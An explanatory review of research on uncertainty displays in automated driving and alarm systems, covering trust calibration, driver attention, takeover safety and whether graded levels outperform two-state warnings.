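# Displaying uncertainty to users of automated systems: graded levels, attention costs and changes in behaviour

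## What an uncertainty display is and what it is meant to change

An uncertainty display is any signal that shows the user of an automated system how likely the system is to fail or be wrong at a given moment or in a given output. The signal can be a number on a dashboard, a strip of coloured light, a vibrating seat or a mark on a doubtful sentence in an AI assistant's answer. Most controlled experiments on how much attention these displays take have used driving simulators, so the discussion starts with cars.

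Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway while its driver reads a book, and it enters fog. The car detects other vehicles partly with lidar, which sends out laser pulses and times their return, and fog droplets scatter those pulses. The car may still keep its lane perfectly well, but it is now more likely to miss something ahead, and the driver cannot tell this from the ride. If she looked up, she would see the fog but not know how much of it the sensors can handle.

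Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, recreated this case in a simulator. Their dashboard showed a stylised heartbeat whose rate rose through four levels, from 50 to 140 beats per minute, as visibility fell from about a kilometre to about 90 metres.

### A driver who may look away

The car in the fog is an example of conditional automation, which is level 3 on the scale from 0 to 5 that the engineering body SAE International maintains. The car does all of the driving under certain conditions, and the driver may do other things but must take over when the car signals for it. FAME's *Level 3* (2025), an entry in a European glossary, reproduces the standard's term for this person, "fallback-ready user". According to the carmakers' association Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the driver has no obligation to watch the road or supervise the system but must always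 be available to resume driving. At level 2, the driver has to watch the road the whole time.

A takeover request is the car's signal that the driver must resume driving within seconds. The term is "request to intervene" in SAE documents and "transition demand" in United Nations rules. An uncertainty display works before that point and requires no action. The side task is whatever the driver does while the car drives itself. UN Regulation 157, in the text that MarkLines carries, requires the car to suspend any on-board screen the driver is using for a side task as soon as it issues the demand, but this does not interrupt a side task such as reading a paper book.

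In the simulated fog, the request to take over came seven seconds before the car would have hit a stopped vehicle. At 70 mph, the car travels roughly 220 metres in that time. In those seven seconds the driver has to put down the book, find out what is on the road, decide whether to brake or change lane, and do it. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in TimesLIVE's *Carmakers advance 'eyes-off' driving as safety and liability concerns grow* (2026), says a level 3 car must be able to keep control for at least six seconds while the driver takes over, and thinks the real figure is probably much higher.

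Pilots also take over from autopilots, but Kunze (2019), in *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, points out that they train for it, have support from a co-pilot and air traffic control, and usually have minutes to respond. Kunze also discusses what the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley calls the automation conundrum: the more reliable the automation becomes, the less likely a person is to be watching when it fails. This can happen even to careful drivers. If failures are very rare, even the best way to divide attention leaves little time for the road, so the driver will probably be looking elsewhere when one occurs.

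Asking drivers to keep watching does not solve this. Kunze cites a simulator study in which 22 people monitored an automated drive for hazards and got worse at spotting them over time. Drivers also cannot memorise the system's limits, some of which its developers may not know.

It is unclear whether carmakers will keep offering this arrangement. BMW and Mercedes-Benz are pulling back from it because of high cost, weak demand and slow regulation, according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026). Volkswagen aims to deliver such cars in 2027, according to Lambert's *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (2026). Because so few of these cars are on the road, researchers have relied on simulators, which also let them stage emergencies without endangering anyone. But people who know they cannot be hurt may react more slowly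 than they would in traffic, so Kunze puts more weight on the direction and relative size of an effect than on the absolute numbers.

### From the display to the takeover

The displayed level is supposed to change the driver's trust in the car, which changes where she directs her attention. Attention to the road should give her situation awareness, which should help her take over better. Kunze and colleagues assembled this sequence from earlier research before they tested it.

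*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review on which much of the later work builds, defines trust as an attitude, specifically the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Some of this trust comes from temperament and some from the setting, and an uncertainty display can do little to change either. The display affects the part that people learn while using the system.

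Situation awareness means perceiving one's surroundings, understanding them and anticipating what comes next. In the simulated emergency, the driver had to notice a stopped vehicle ahead and another passing on the right, understand that together they blocked both lanes, and anticipate where each would be a few seconds later. A driver who has been glancing at the road since the fog thickened has already begun all three tasks.

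Any link can fail while the others hold. The driver may not notice the heartbeat because she is looking at her book. She may notice it but trust the car as much as before, because it has driven faultlessly for weeks. She may trust the car less and still finish the chapter. Lee and See stress that trust guides reliance without determining it, and workload or lack of time can outweigh it. She may also look at the road without taking anything in. Even if she understands the scene completely, she may turn the wheel too sharply.

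A display can also change where drivers look without changing how much they trust the car. Kunze and colleagues' screen turned red for half a second whenever the level rose, and a flash like that can draw the eyes by itself. Recording only the takeover would not show whether the display had changed drivers' trust or merely startled them into looking up.

An uncertainty display also takes up some of the attention it is meant to redirect. Its attention cost is the gaze time and effort a user spends reading or watching it, plus the work lost as a result. While a driver looks at a heartbeat shown on the dashboard, for example, she sees neither the road nor her book. Designers reduce attention cost with peripheral displays, such as light strips or vibrating seats, which a person can perceive without looking straight at them.

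### Trust that fits the system

An uncertainty display should mainly prevent overreliance, which means accepting a system's action or answer when it is wrong. But lowering trust is not an aim in itself, because trusting a system too little also does harm. Lee and See give examples of both problems. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost the benefits. A display would also fail if it made drivers grip the wheel on a clear day, because conditional automation is meant to let them do something else.

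Lee and See describe appropriate trust by three properties: calibration, resolution and specificity.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Trust above the system's capability is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust.

Resolution is how much a user's trust changes when the system's capability changes. In a hypothetical case, a car can handle 99 of 100 stretches of road in clear air but only 70 of 100 in thick fog. If a driver's trust falls from 88 per cent to 82 per cent when the fog comes down, it has dropped by 6 points while the car's capability has dropped by 29. Her average trust over a winter may be about right, but she trusts the car too little in clear air and too much in fog.

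Specificity is the degree to which a person's trust applies to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. A driver with high functional specificity can doubt the steering where the lane markings have faded and still rely on the car to keep its distance. With high temporal specificity, she trusts the car less during ten minutes of fog, not just after a month of poor performance. A manual can correct her general opinion of the car, but she needs live information to adjust her trust as the car's capability changes from minute to minute, and this is much of the argument for uncertainty displays.

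People do not readily judge the parts of a system separately. Kunze describes a 2010 experiment in which the psychologists Keller and Rice had 36 people watch two gauges, each with an automated aid that detected failures. When one aid was perfect and the other was not, people monitored the two gauges about equally well, as if the weaker aid had lowered their trust in the perfect one. The gauges sat side by side and both aids used the same voice, which may have encouraged people to treat the aids as one. In a later experiment with eight gauges, the effect was weaker but still present, even though seven of the eight aids never erred.

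Trust calibration, in Lee and See's sense, is the match between a user's trust and the system's capabilities. The display also has to be calibrated, and signal calibration is the match between the uncertainty a system displays and how often it is wrong. Suppose the display shows a one-in-ten chance of failure in fog, but the car fails on three in ten such drives. A driver who believes the display will overtrust the car, even though she is responding as its designers hoped. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) therefore measures calibrated trust against the system's objective capabilities and actual performance. The heartbeat in the fog experiment followed visibility, not a counted failure rate, so that study can show how people respond to a displayed level but not whether the level was right.

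Displays also differ in their number of levels and their granularity. Graded levels are three or more ordered steps of uncertainty, unlike a warning that is only on or off. Granularity is how much of a system or its output the uncertainty applies to, which may be the whole car, one function such as steering, or a single word in a text. The heartbeat had four graded levels and covered the whole car. A lamp that lit up only when the steering became unreliable would have finer granularity but no graded levels.

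### How researchers measure each link

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. In the study by Kunze and colleagues, the experimenter asked participants at intervals during the drive how far, in per cent, they currently trusted the car to drive safely. This question takes a few seconds, whereas the twelve-item questionnaire common in the field would have interrupted the drive every time. However, the answer is only a single number, and people do not always act on the trust they report.

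Eye tracking records where people look, which is only an indirect measure of their attention. The monitoring ratio is the share of time a person's gaze rests on a given area, such as the road or the display. If fixations on the road add up to 10 seconds in a 40-second stretch, the monitoring ratio for the road is 0.25. Monitoring frequency is the number of glances per second at an area. The monitoring ratios for all areas add up to slightly less than one because the eyes spend some time moving between areas. Kunze warns against comparing absolute ratios between studies because fixation length depends on the task.

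Performance on the side task is a second measure of attention. In the fog experiment, participants did a search puzzle on a tablet, deciding whether a target was present among distracting symbols, and the researchers counted solutions per minute. The count may fall because drivers are watching the road, which is what the display is meant to make them do in fog, or because they are looking at the display itself, which only uses up attention. The researchers need the gaze record to tell which.

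To test situation awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze the simulation without warning, blank every screen and ask the driver about the surrounding traffic. They then score the answers against what the simulation contained. Freezing the drive disturbs whatever follows, so Kunze and colleagues ran the test about halfway through, in a scene that copied the later emergency without the stopped vehicle, and took no other measurements for a while afterwards. The score therefore measures what drivers knew in a similar scene, as a proxy for what they knew in the emergency itself.

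Part of the attention a display takes up shows up as workload, which is not itself a link in the chain. The standard measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, their own performance and frustration. They fill it in from memory after the drive. People tend to perform best at a moderate level of arousal, and a driver with too little to do can be as unprepared as one with too much, so a low score is not ideal.

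The quality of the takeover comes from the simulator's own log. Time-to-collision is the number of seconds left before two vehicles meet if neither driver does anything about it:

$$\text{time-to-collision} = \frac{\text{gap to the vehicle ahead}}{\text{own speed} - \text{speed of the vehicle ahead}}$$

Time-to-collision is defined only while the car is closing in on something. The minimum time-to-collision is the smallest value during the manoeuvre, so higher is safer. A driver who approaches a stopped car at 30 metres per second and starts to change lanes 60 metres behind it has let the time-to-collision fall to two seconds. Kunze and colleagues also logged peak sideways acceleration, which is high in a violent swerve, and the time from the takeover request to the first movement of the wheel or a pedal. Reaction time alone is a poor measure of safety, because a driver can grab the wheel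 at once and still steer into the car alongside.

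## What drivers do when a car shows how unsure it is

Two driving experiments from 2013 reached opposite results on trust. In one, drivers who saw an uncertainty display trusted the car more than drivers without one, and the researchers concluded that the display had improved cooperation between driver and car. In the other, drivers who saw a display trusted the car less, and the researchers concluded that the display had helped them match their trust to the car's abilities. The fog experiment with the heartbeat, published in 2019, helps reconcile these results because the researchers asked about trust at several levels of uncertainty during the same drive.

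### One symbol and seven bars

In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) used a two-state display that showed a symbol on the dashboard when the simulated car was in an unclear situation and no symbol otherwise. Kunze describes the symbol as a stylised face and gesture expressing uncertainty. One group drove with the display and another without it, and both groups used a more reliable and a less reliable version of the automation. The drivers worked on side tasks and had to cooperate with the automation to stay safe, and it malfunctioned more than once.

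When the automation failed, drivers who had the uncertainty symbol kept a longer time-to-collision than those without it. They also seemed to be more aware of their surroundings and to understand better that the car could fail. Yet they trusted the car more and accepted it more readily.

Beller and colleagues analysed part of their data with quantile regression, which can compare groups at any point of a distribution, for instance among the drivers who came closest to a crash. Averages alone can mislead. If a display gave two more seconds to drivers who already had ten to spare and none to drivers who had one, the average would rise without any crash becoming less likely.

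In *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving*, Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) put 59 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself through snow. One group saw seven bars on the dashboard, each for one level of uncertainty, and the other saw no bars. Drivers with the bars took over faster when the car needed them to. Before that, they had looked away from the road more and spent longer on other tasks. They also trusted the car less.

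Oddly, the drivers who trusted the car less also watched the road less. They may have relied on the bars instead. A driver who can glance at the dashboard and see that the car is handling the conditions has less reason to look outside, even if she doubts its ability in snow. She has shifted some of her trust from the car to the display, which is safe as long as the display is right.

Neither experiment shows much about the effect of displaying several levels of uncertainty. Beller and colleagues' display had only two states. Helldin and colleagues compared people who saw seven bars with people who saw none, so the result could have been the same if drivers only distinguished "plenty" of bars from "few". Kunze and colleagues knew of no earlier driving study that had tested whether drivers' trust is more appropriate when it varies in finer steps.

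### Why trust rose in one study and fell in the other

Drivers can trust a car too little as well as too much, so better calibration can raise or lower their trust. Suppose a car can handle 80 of 100 difficult stretches of road. Drivers who have never seen it fail might put their trust at 95 per cent, while drivers who have just seen it fail three times might put theirs at 50. A display that brought everyone to 80 per cent would lower trust in the first group and raise it in the second.

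A fall in trust is evidence of better calibration only if people trusted the car too much to begin with, and a rise only if they trusted it too little. Without some benchmark for how much trust the car deserved, researchers can call any change an improvement. Beller and colleagues had a partial benchmark, because they varied the automation's reliability and also looked at whether drivers knew that it could fail. Helldin and colleagues could reasonably assume that snow makes an automated car less capable, but they would still need to know how far trust should have dropped, and whether the drivers who saw the bars ended up trusting the car too little.

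The experiments also differed in ways that could have reversed the effect. Drivers in Beller and colleagues' experiment experienced several malfunctions. People probably forgive a failure more easily if a symbol has just appeared on the dashboard than if the car fails without warning, so the group without the symbol may have lost more trust. The symbol group's trust would then be higher by comparison, even if the symbol never made anyone more confident.

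When a symbol appears only in unclear situations, drivers can take its absence to mean that the car can handle the situation. In snow, the bars are more likely to remind drivers of the car's limits for much of the drive. Drivers asked about trust may also interpret the question differently. Some will rate the car's driving at that moment, and others will rate the car and display together. A driver can reasonably trust a car less in snow because of its display and still prefer it to a car without one.

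Research on other machines has found that human-like features can raise trust, which is partly why Kunze and colleagues chose a heartbeat. The heartbeat did not raise trust, even when the uncertainty was at its lowest. Kunze and colleagues suggest that people respond this way only to human features they recognise easily, such as faces. If so, some of the extra trust in Beller and colleagues' study may have come from the face on the dashboard rather than from calibration. None of the three experiments varied these features separately, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

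Heesen and Baumann (2013), in *Uncertainty feedback as component in the interaction design for highly automated vehicles*, compared uncertainty information with conventional alarms in a simulator study of 50 people, a more demanding test than a comparison with no display. Drivers who received the uncertainty information understood the system better and, in the researchers' words, showed "adjusted trust in automation". "Adjusted" could mean that trust rose or fell. Across this literature, a reader who wants to know whether displays raise or lower trust has to check each study's conditions and what the display was compared with.

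### Trust and side tasks in the fog

Kunze and colleagues recruited 34 unpaid volunteers, aged 19 to 52, and split them into two groups of 17. Both groups took the same 20-minute trip on a two-lane motorway, with the same changes in the fog, but only one group had the heartbeat on the dashboard.

Before the trip, everyone watched a video explaining that automated cars were still far from perfect. They then practised for 30 to 40 minutes, including several emergency manoeuvres and a takeover request. The drivers without the heartbeat therefore knew that the car might fail, but had no indication of when.

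In the search puzzle, drivers had to decide whether a collection of letters contained either a blue letter or the letter S. Kunze gives the average results at each level of fog:

| Visibility | Heartbeat shown (beats per minute) | Trust without display | Trust with display | Puzzles per minute without display | Puzzles per minute with display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 1,000 m | 50 | 76.8% | 76.7% | 28.7 | 24.6 |
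| about 700 m | 80 | 72.3% | 63.2% | 27.8 | 19.6 |
| about 400 m | 110 | 78.7% | 42.9% | 28.4 | 17.2 |
| about 90 m | 140 | no rating taken | no rating taken | 27.5 | 14.4 |

Drivers without the heartbeat display hardly reacted to the fog. They could see it through the windscreen, yet their trust stayed between 72 and 79 per cent and they solved about 28 puzzles a minute whatever the visibility. Kunze concedes that fog on a projection screen is flat, and real fog might have worried them more. Still, a general warning that automated cars can fail was clearly not enough to make them see the fog as a reason this car might fail.

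Among drivers with the heartbeat display, trust fell by about 13 points at the first step and another 20 at the second. They also solved fewer puzzles at every step, and in the thickest fog they solved about half as many as the other group. In the researchers' statistical models, visibility affected both trust and puzzle solving differently in the two groups, and differences that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments.

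These figures help settle the dispute about trust. If Kunze and colleagues had asked about trust only in clear air, they would have found no difference between the groups, whereas at 110 beats per minute alone they would have found that the display cut trust almost in half. Averaged over the three levels, trust was 61 per cent with the display and 76 per cent without it, but those averages depend on how much fog the researchers put into the drive. An experiment in snow should therefore find that the display lowers trust, as Helldin and colleagues did.

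This does not explain the rise in Beller and colleagues' study, because in the fog experiment drivers with the heartbeat did not trust the car noticeably more at any level. Apart from the missing face, one reason Kunze offers is that a display that shows the car's imperfections may make people more cautious with their ratings even when all is well. The only failure in the fog experiment came after the last trust rating, so any advantage that a display gains by preparing people for failures could not have appeared in the ratings.

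The pattern is consistent with good resolution. But without a measured failure rate, nobody knows whether trust was also well calibrated, including whether 43 per cent was the right amount at 400 metres.

Kunze and colleagues also found that trust and attention moved together, as the chain from display to takeover requires. Drivers solved more puzzles when they reported more trust, and those who glanced more often at the road and the dashboard reported less trust. But the link was small, as each additional percentage point of trust went with 0.064 more puzzles a minute. Trust in the display group fell by 34 points between clear air and 110 beats per minute. At this rate, the drivers would have solved about two fewer puzzles a minute, but they solved about seven fewer.

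In the same model, drivers with the heartbeat solved about seven fewer puzzles a minute than drivers without it who reported equal trust. Reported trust therefore leaves much of the change in attention unexplained. The red flash may have drawn drivers' eyes by itself, and checking the heartbeat also took time. The single trust rating may also be too crude, since random error in people's answers makes a real link look weaker than it is.

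### What drivers knew and how they took over

Halfway through the trip, drivers answered four questions that tested their situation awareness: which lane they were in, whether other vehicles were nearby, where those vehicles were, and how fast the closest one was moving relative to their own car. Drivers with the heartbeat display gave 46 correct answers out of 68, and drivers without it gave 33.

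Most of this advantage came from the two easiest questions. Thirteen drivers with the display knew their lane, compared with eight without it, and fifteen compared with ten knew whether other vehicles were nearby. The difference was smaller for the positions of those vehicles, which nine drivers with the display and seven without it knew, and for relative speed, where the numbers were nine and eight. Drivers most need to know position and speed when deciding whether they can change lanes. The statistical test also treats all 136 answers as independent, although each person gave four of them and someone who was looking at the tablet probably got several wrong at once. The reported 3.7 per cent probability of a chance result is therefore likely to be too low.

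The takeover came at the end of the trip, after 40 seconds of the thickest fog, with one vehicle stopped ahead and another passing at 89 mph. The dashboard flashed red three times a second, the car sounded a series of tones, and the automation switched off immediately. Drivers whose car had shown the heartbeat averaged a minimum time-to-collision of 2.77 seconds, compared with 1.64 seconds for the others.

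That is a large difference in a manoeuvre that lasts only a few seconds, but the estimate is imprecise. With 17 people in each group and one takeover per person, the results are compatible with a true benefit of about 0.1 to 2.1 seconds. Kunze accepted this loss of precision to keep the study realistic. Cars that fail several times an hour would never reach the market, and people become complacent only after the automation has worked without fault for a while.

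Drivers with the display first touched the controls after 2.09 seconds on average, and drivers without it after 2.36, but the difference was not significant. Helldin and colleagues had found clearly faster takeovers with a display. Kunze and colleagues suggest that the search puzzle kept both of their groups alert, leaving no drowsiness for the display to prevent. The sample may also have been too small, because reaction times varied so much between drivers that the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of half a second.

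If drivers did not react sooner, they must have gained their extra margin from what they did next. The stopped vehicle was about 220 metres away when the request came, and visibility in the fog was only about 90 metres. Drivers who had been watching the road could hardly have seen the obstacle, but they could have known which lane they were in and whether anyone was coming up beside them. Knowing about the surrounding traffic and expecting some kind of trouble probably helped them.

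In the journal article, Kunze and colleagues also report that drivers with the heartbeat display swerved less sharply, with a peak sideways acceleration of 1.64 metres per second squared against 2.45 for drivers without it. For the thesis, Kunze removed readings unconnected with the takeover, such as one recorded 15 seconds after the request, when the car had already passed the stopped vehicle. The peaks were then 2.02 and 2.28, and the difference was no longer significant, so there is little reason to believe that the display made the manoeuvre smoother. In both groups, the acceleration was far above what passengers find comfortable.

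The simulator's software also did not let drivers switch off the automation before the takeover request. On a real road, a driver who saw 140 beats per minute and thick fog might well prefer to take the wheel and slow down long before any emergency. The result may therefore understate how much a display can improve safety, though drivers who take over too readily would lose much of the benefit of automation.

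Kunze and colleagues tested more than a dozen outcomes, so one or two could be significant at the 3 or 4 per cent level by chance. The results for time-to-collision and the awareness questions are both at that level. The evidence for changes in trust, puzzle solving, glances and effort is much stronger. The fog experiment alone therefore gives better evidence that the display changes how drivers behave before a takeover than that it makes the takeover safer. Beller and colleagues also found longer times-to-collision, using a different display and several failures, which makes a real safety benefit more credible.

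### What the heartbeat cost

In the 40 seconds before the takeover request, drivers looked at the heartbeat for 12.06 per cent of the time, or 4.8 seconds. An appendix to Kunze's thesis gives 11.4 per cent; counting the one failed eye recording as a zero would produce a gap of about this size. Kunze and colleagues note that drivers were not looking at the road during this time, and cite research linking long glances away from the road to crashes.

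Drivers took the time they spent looking at the heartbeat display from the tablet, not from the road. Over the same 40 seconds, drivers with the display looked at the road for about 14 seconds and at the tablet for less than three. Drivers without it looked at the road for less than five seconds and at the tablet for about 18. Still, a better display could have had the same effect without drawing drivers' eyes to itself for five seconds.

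The gaze figures need some caution because, in both groups, the recorded shares for the road, the instruments, the tablet and the heartbeat add up to little more than half of the time. Eye movements between these areas would not explain so large a gap, so the eye tracker must have missed a good deal or recorded looks elsewhere. If the missing time was similar in both groups, the comparison between them still holds, but the heartbeat's share of attention is less certain. It made up about a fifth of the gaze that the researchers could assign to one of the four areas.

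The distraction is harder to justify in clear air. The display then showed 50 beats per minute, meaning that the car was coping as well as it ever would. Drivers with the display trusted the car as much as drivers without it, but they solved about 14 per cent fewer puzzles (24.6 a minute instead of 28.7). In the 40-second stretch of clear air that Kunze and colleagues analysed, drivers with the display glanced at the road or the dashboard about 11 times, compared with about four times for drivers without it. Those with the display spent roughly 5 per cent of the time looking at the heartbeat, which had not changed.

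A display is supposed to free drivers to look elsewhere when the car is doing well, but this one prompted extra glances even then. That matters more than the results in thick fog, because a car on ordinary roads would presumably spend most of its time in good conditions. Some of the extra glances went to the road, which a cautious engineer might welcome. But conditional automation permits drivers to look elsewhere, and the display took away some of that freedom whether or not there was anything to worry about.

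By contrast, Helldin and colleagues' drivers looked at the road less and did more of other things when they could see the bars. The two experiments differed in their displays, weather and tasks, and it is not obvious which of these differences mattered. The search puzzle demanded constant visual attention, so every glance at the heartbeat interrupted it, whereas a driver talking on the phone could check seven bars while hardly interrupting the call.

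On the workload questionnaire, drivers shown the heartbeat rated their effort at 5.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.7 for drivers without it. Ratings of mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance and frustration did not differ significantly. In interviews afterwards, the drivers shown the heartbeat said they particularly disliked having to keep checking the display for changes. The red flash should have reduced this checking, but it marked only rises and lasted half a second. The complaint led Kunze to try light strips and a vibrating seat in place of the dashboard display.

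The display did not make people uneasy, at least over 20 minutes, though Kunze and colleagues had thought it might because it kept reminding them that the car could fail. Frustration was almost identical in the two groups, at 3.3 and 3.2. The quickening heartbeat on the dashboard did not quicken the driver's own either. The researchers had recorded heart rates partly to check for this. The takeover request raised people's heart rate by about one beat per minute, and by no more among those who had the display.

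### Whether drivers used all four levels

Kunze and colleagues conclude that drivers can adjust to several levels of uncertainty. Average trust and puzzle solving both fell step by step, which appears to support this, but only the puzzle data cover all four levels. The researchers took no trust ratings in the thickest fog, so the trust data cover three. The gaze data cover two, because the researchers compared 40 seconds at the lowest level with 40 seconds at the highest and did not analyse the levels in between. The gaze data show that drivers distinguished 50 beats per minute from 140, but a simple warning would also have let them distinguish low uncertainty from high.

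The statistical analysis also doesn't establish whether drivers used the middle levels. Kunze and colleagues treated visibility as a continuous quantity and fitted a straight line to the results. For drivers with the display, the line rose by about 3.6 puzzles a minute with each clearer level of fog. But a fitted line can slope even when people distinguish only two states. If drivers solved 24.6 puzzles a minute at 50 beats and 17 at every other level, their response would have a single step, yet a line fitted to the four averages would still rise by about 2.3 puzzles per level. To show that drivers used the middle levels, the researchers would have had to compare neighbouring levels directly or check whether a graded model fits better than one with a single step.

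The averages favour a graded response. Drivers solved 5 fewer puzzles a minute at 80 beats than at 50, a further 2.5 fewer at 110 and another 2.8 fewer at 140. But average trust would also fall gradually if each driver stopped trusting the car abruptly, some at 80 beats and others at 110. The ratings in the display group spread further apart as the heartbeat rose, from a standard deviation of 15 points at 50 beats to 19 at 80 and 25 at 110, while drivers without the display showed no such trend. One would expect this if drivers stopped trusting the car at different points, although it could also mean that they all responded gradually, some more strongly than others.

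A designer might want to show several levels of uncertainty because a two-state warning forces the carmaker to choose one threshold for everybody, and the warning will come too early for some drivers and too late for others. A graded display lets each driver choose her own threshold.

Another difficulty is that every driver met the fog levels in the same order, so a driver's response to 110 beats per minute may depend on what she had seen before it and how long she had been driving. Fatigue or practice alone cannot explain the results, because drivers without the display followed the same order and their puzzle rate hardly changed. But drivers with the display may have grown warier of its changes, or bored by them, as the trip went on. Kunze and colleagues fixed the order so that the most dangerous conditions came near the end, when complacency should be strongest.

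Drivers may also have been responding to the weather rather than to the number on the dashboard. The displayed heartbeat followed the fog exactly. After one or two rises, a driver could have worked out that fog was a problem for the car and begun judging the danger through the windscreen. Her behaviour would then have changed in step with the heartbeat even if she had stopped reading it. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to change the displayed level while the view stayed the same, as would happen with a dirty sensor or a software fault.

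This makes it more serious that no group in the fog experiment had a two-state display. Kunze argues that a single warning would send drivers' full attention to the road whenever uncertainty crossed the threshold, whereas a gradual display lets them continue part of their side task at intermediate levels. The argument is sensible, but the experiment did not test it. Drivers given a single warning might have used it as a reminder to look outside and then adjusted to the thickness of the fog by eye, with fewer glances at the dashboard. Heesen and Baumann's comparison with conventional alarms is the closest to this test, and its results favour showing uncertainty, but an alarm may differ from an uncertainty display in timing as well as in number of levels.

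## How many levels of uncertainty people can use

The fog experiment did not test whether a single warning lamp would work as well as four levels. A short calculation shows that it would in some situations.

### When one warning is enough

Suppose an automated car is always in one of four states, in which its chance of failing on the next stretch of road is 1, 5, 20 or 60 per cent. The driver has only one possible response, which is to look up and check. Checking costs her an amount c in lost time and concentration, and it always prevents the harm. If the car fails while she is not looking, she suffers a loss L. When the chance of failure is p, checking pays if

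$$p \times L > c$$

or, equivalently, if p is greater than c/L. With L at 100 and c at 10, she should check whenever the chance of failure is above 10 per cent. That means checking at 20 and 60 per cent and reading on at 1 and 5. A two-state warning that comes on anywhere between 5 and 20 per cent leads to the same choices. Knowing whether the chance is 20 or 60 per cent is no use to her, because she does the same thing either way.

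In an example with 100 stretches of road, 70 are in the 1 per cent state, 20 in the 5 per cent state, 8 in the 20 per cent state and 2 in the 60 per cent state. Without a display, the driver faces an average chance of 4.5 per cent, which is too low to justify checking, so she expects to lose 450. With the two-state warning, she checks ten times at a total cost of 100 and expects to lose 170 on the other 90 stretches, which makes 270 altogether. A display with four levels gives the same total. If the two-state warning is badly placed and comes on only at 60 per cent, the total rises to 350.

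A carmaker can place the threshold well only if it knows c and L, and both vary between drivers and from one minute to the next. For a driver who has finished her book, c may be only 2, so she should check at 5 per cent as well. But the warning set for the first driver stays off at 5 per cent. While it is off, the chance of failure averages 1.9 per cent, just below the 2 per cent that would justify a check. Her total is 190 with this warning and 130 with four levels. Drivers could set the threshold themselves, but they would have to change it whenever they switched activities.

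Extra levels can also help when responses come in degrees. Suppose that glancing at the road more often costs 2 and halves the expected loss from a failure, that stopping the side task costs 7 and removes four-fifths of it, and that taking the wheel costs 16 and removes all of it. With L still at 100, the expected cost of each response on one stretch of road is:

| Chance of failure | Carry on | Glance more often | Stop the side task | Take the wheel |
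|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **1** | 2.5 | 7.2 | 16 |
| 5% | 5 | **4.5** | 8 | 16 |
| 20% | 20 | 12 | **11** | 16 |
| 60% | 60 | 32 | 19 | **16** |

Each level now calls for a different response, but four levels are only slightly better than two. Over the same 100 stretches, a driver who always picks the response with the lowest loss has a total loss of 280 with four levels. With a single warning that comes on at a threshold between 5 and 20 per cent, she carries on while it is off and stops the side task while it is on, for a total of 296. With no display, she glances often the whole time, for a total of 425. Going from no display to two levels saves 129, and going from two levels to four saves another 16. Other numbers would make the extra levels more valuable, but near a threshold two responses always have almost the same loss, so choosing the wrong one does little harm.

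All of this assumes that the driver reads the level correctly and picks the cheapest response, and people often do neither.

### Alarms that state a probability

Alarm researchers have compared two-state and multi-level signals since the 1980s. Designers usually set a two-state alarm to go off on weak evidence so that it misses as few faults as possible. Most of its alarms are then false, and people begin to ignore them (the cry-wolf effect). In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the likelihood alarm, which also shows how likely the fault is to be real.

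*Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations* (Colcombe, 2006) compared a two-state alarm with a four-state one. Participants did an easy or hard tracking task while the alarm helped them with a second, diagnostic task. The four states were white (silence), green ("possible signal"), yellow ("likely signal") and magenta ("urgent signal"). Tracking was equally good with both alarms. The four-state alarm improved the diagnoses, but only when the tracking was hard. Only four people took part, so the result justifies little more than further study.

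One reason to expect a benefit is that people do not apply a threshold as the calculation requires. *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays* (Clark and Bustamante, 2008) describes a habit called probability matching. If four in five alarms are real, people respond to about four in five of them. When a needless response and a missed fault are equally bad, someone who matches is right only 68 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for someone who responds to every alarm. A likelihood alarm reduces the harm from matching by sorting alerts into more and less credible ones.

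Clark and Bustamante had 40 students fly a simulated aircraft, manage its fuel and decide whether to look into engine alarms. Their decisions were more accurate with the likelihood alarm than with a two-state one, especially when engine faults were rare. When 90 per cent of alarms are real, users have few false ones to identify.

The most informative experiments come from the Technical University of Berlin. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk gave 44 students two jobs in a simulated chemical plant. The students ordered supplies, which meant subtracting three-digit numbers, and decided whether to repair containers that an alarm system had inspected but they could not inspect themselves. They earned 1.5 points for each correct order and lost 2 for each good container they repaired or faulty one they passed. Beforehand, they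 practised on 100 containers with feedback and then learned how often each kind of alert was right.

Of the 100 containers in the main test, 30 were faulty. All three systems showed green for 32 containers and raised some kind of alert for the other 68, but they divided those alerts differently:

| System | Alert | Containers | Chance of a real fault | Average number repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
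| Two-state | red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three-level | red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four-level | red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students made the fewest wrong decisions with four levels and the most with two, and the difference came from needless repairs. Missed faults did not differ significantly. The repair counts imply about 14 missed faults with two levels and 10 with four, but groups of about 15 people may be too small to confirm that gap. The extra levels did not help students complete more orders.

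Both mistakes carry the same penalty, so a repair is worthwhile only when the chance of a fault is above 50 per cent. An ideal user of the three-level system would repair at red, ignore yellow and make about 18 mistakes. The fourth level would not reduce that number, because an amber container is as likely to be good as faulty, so repairing it is no better than ignoring it. Judging by the repair counts, however, students made about 23 mistakes with three levels and 19 with four. With three levels, they repaired nearly a quarter of the yellow containers, and most of those repairs were unnecessary. With four, yellow indicated a lower chance of a fault, and they almost always ignored it.

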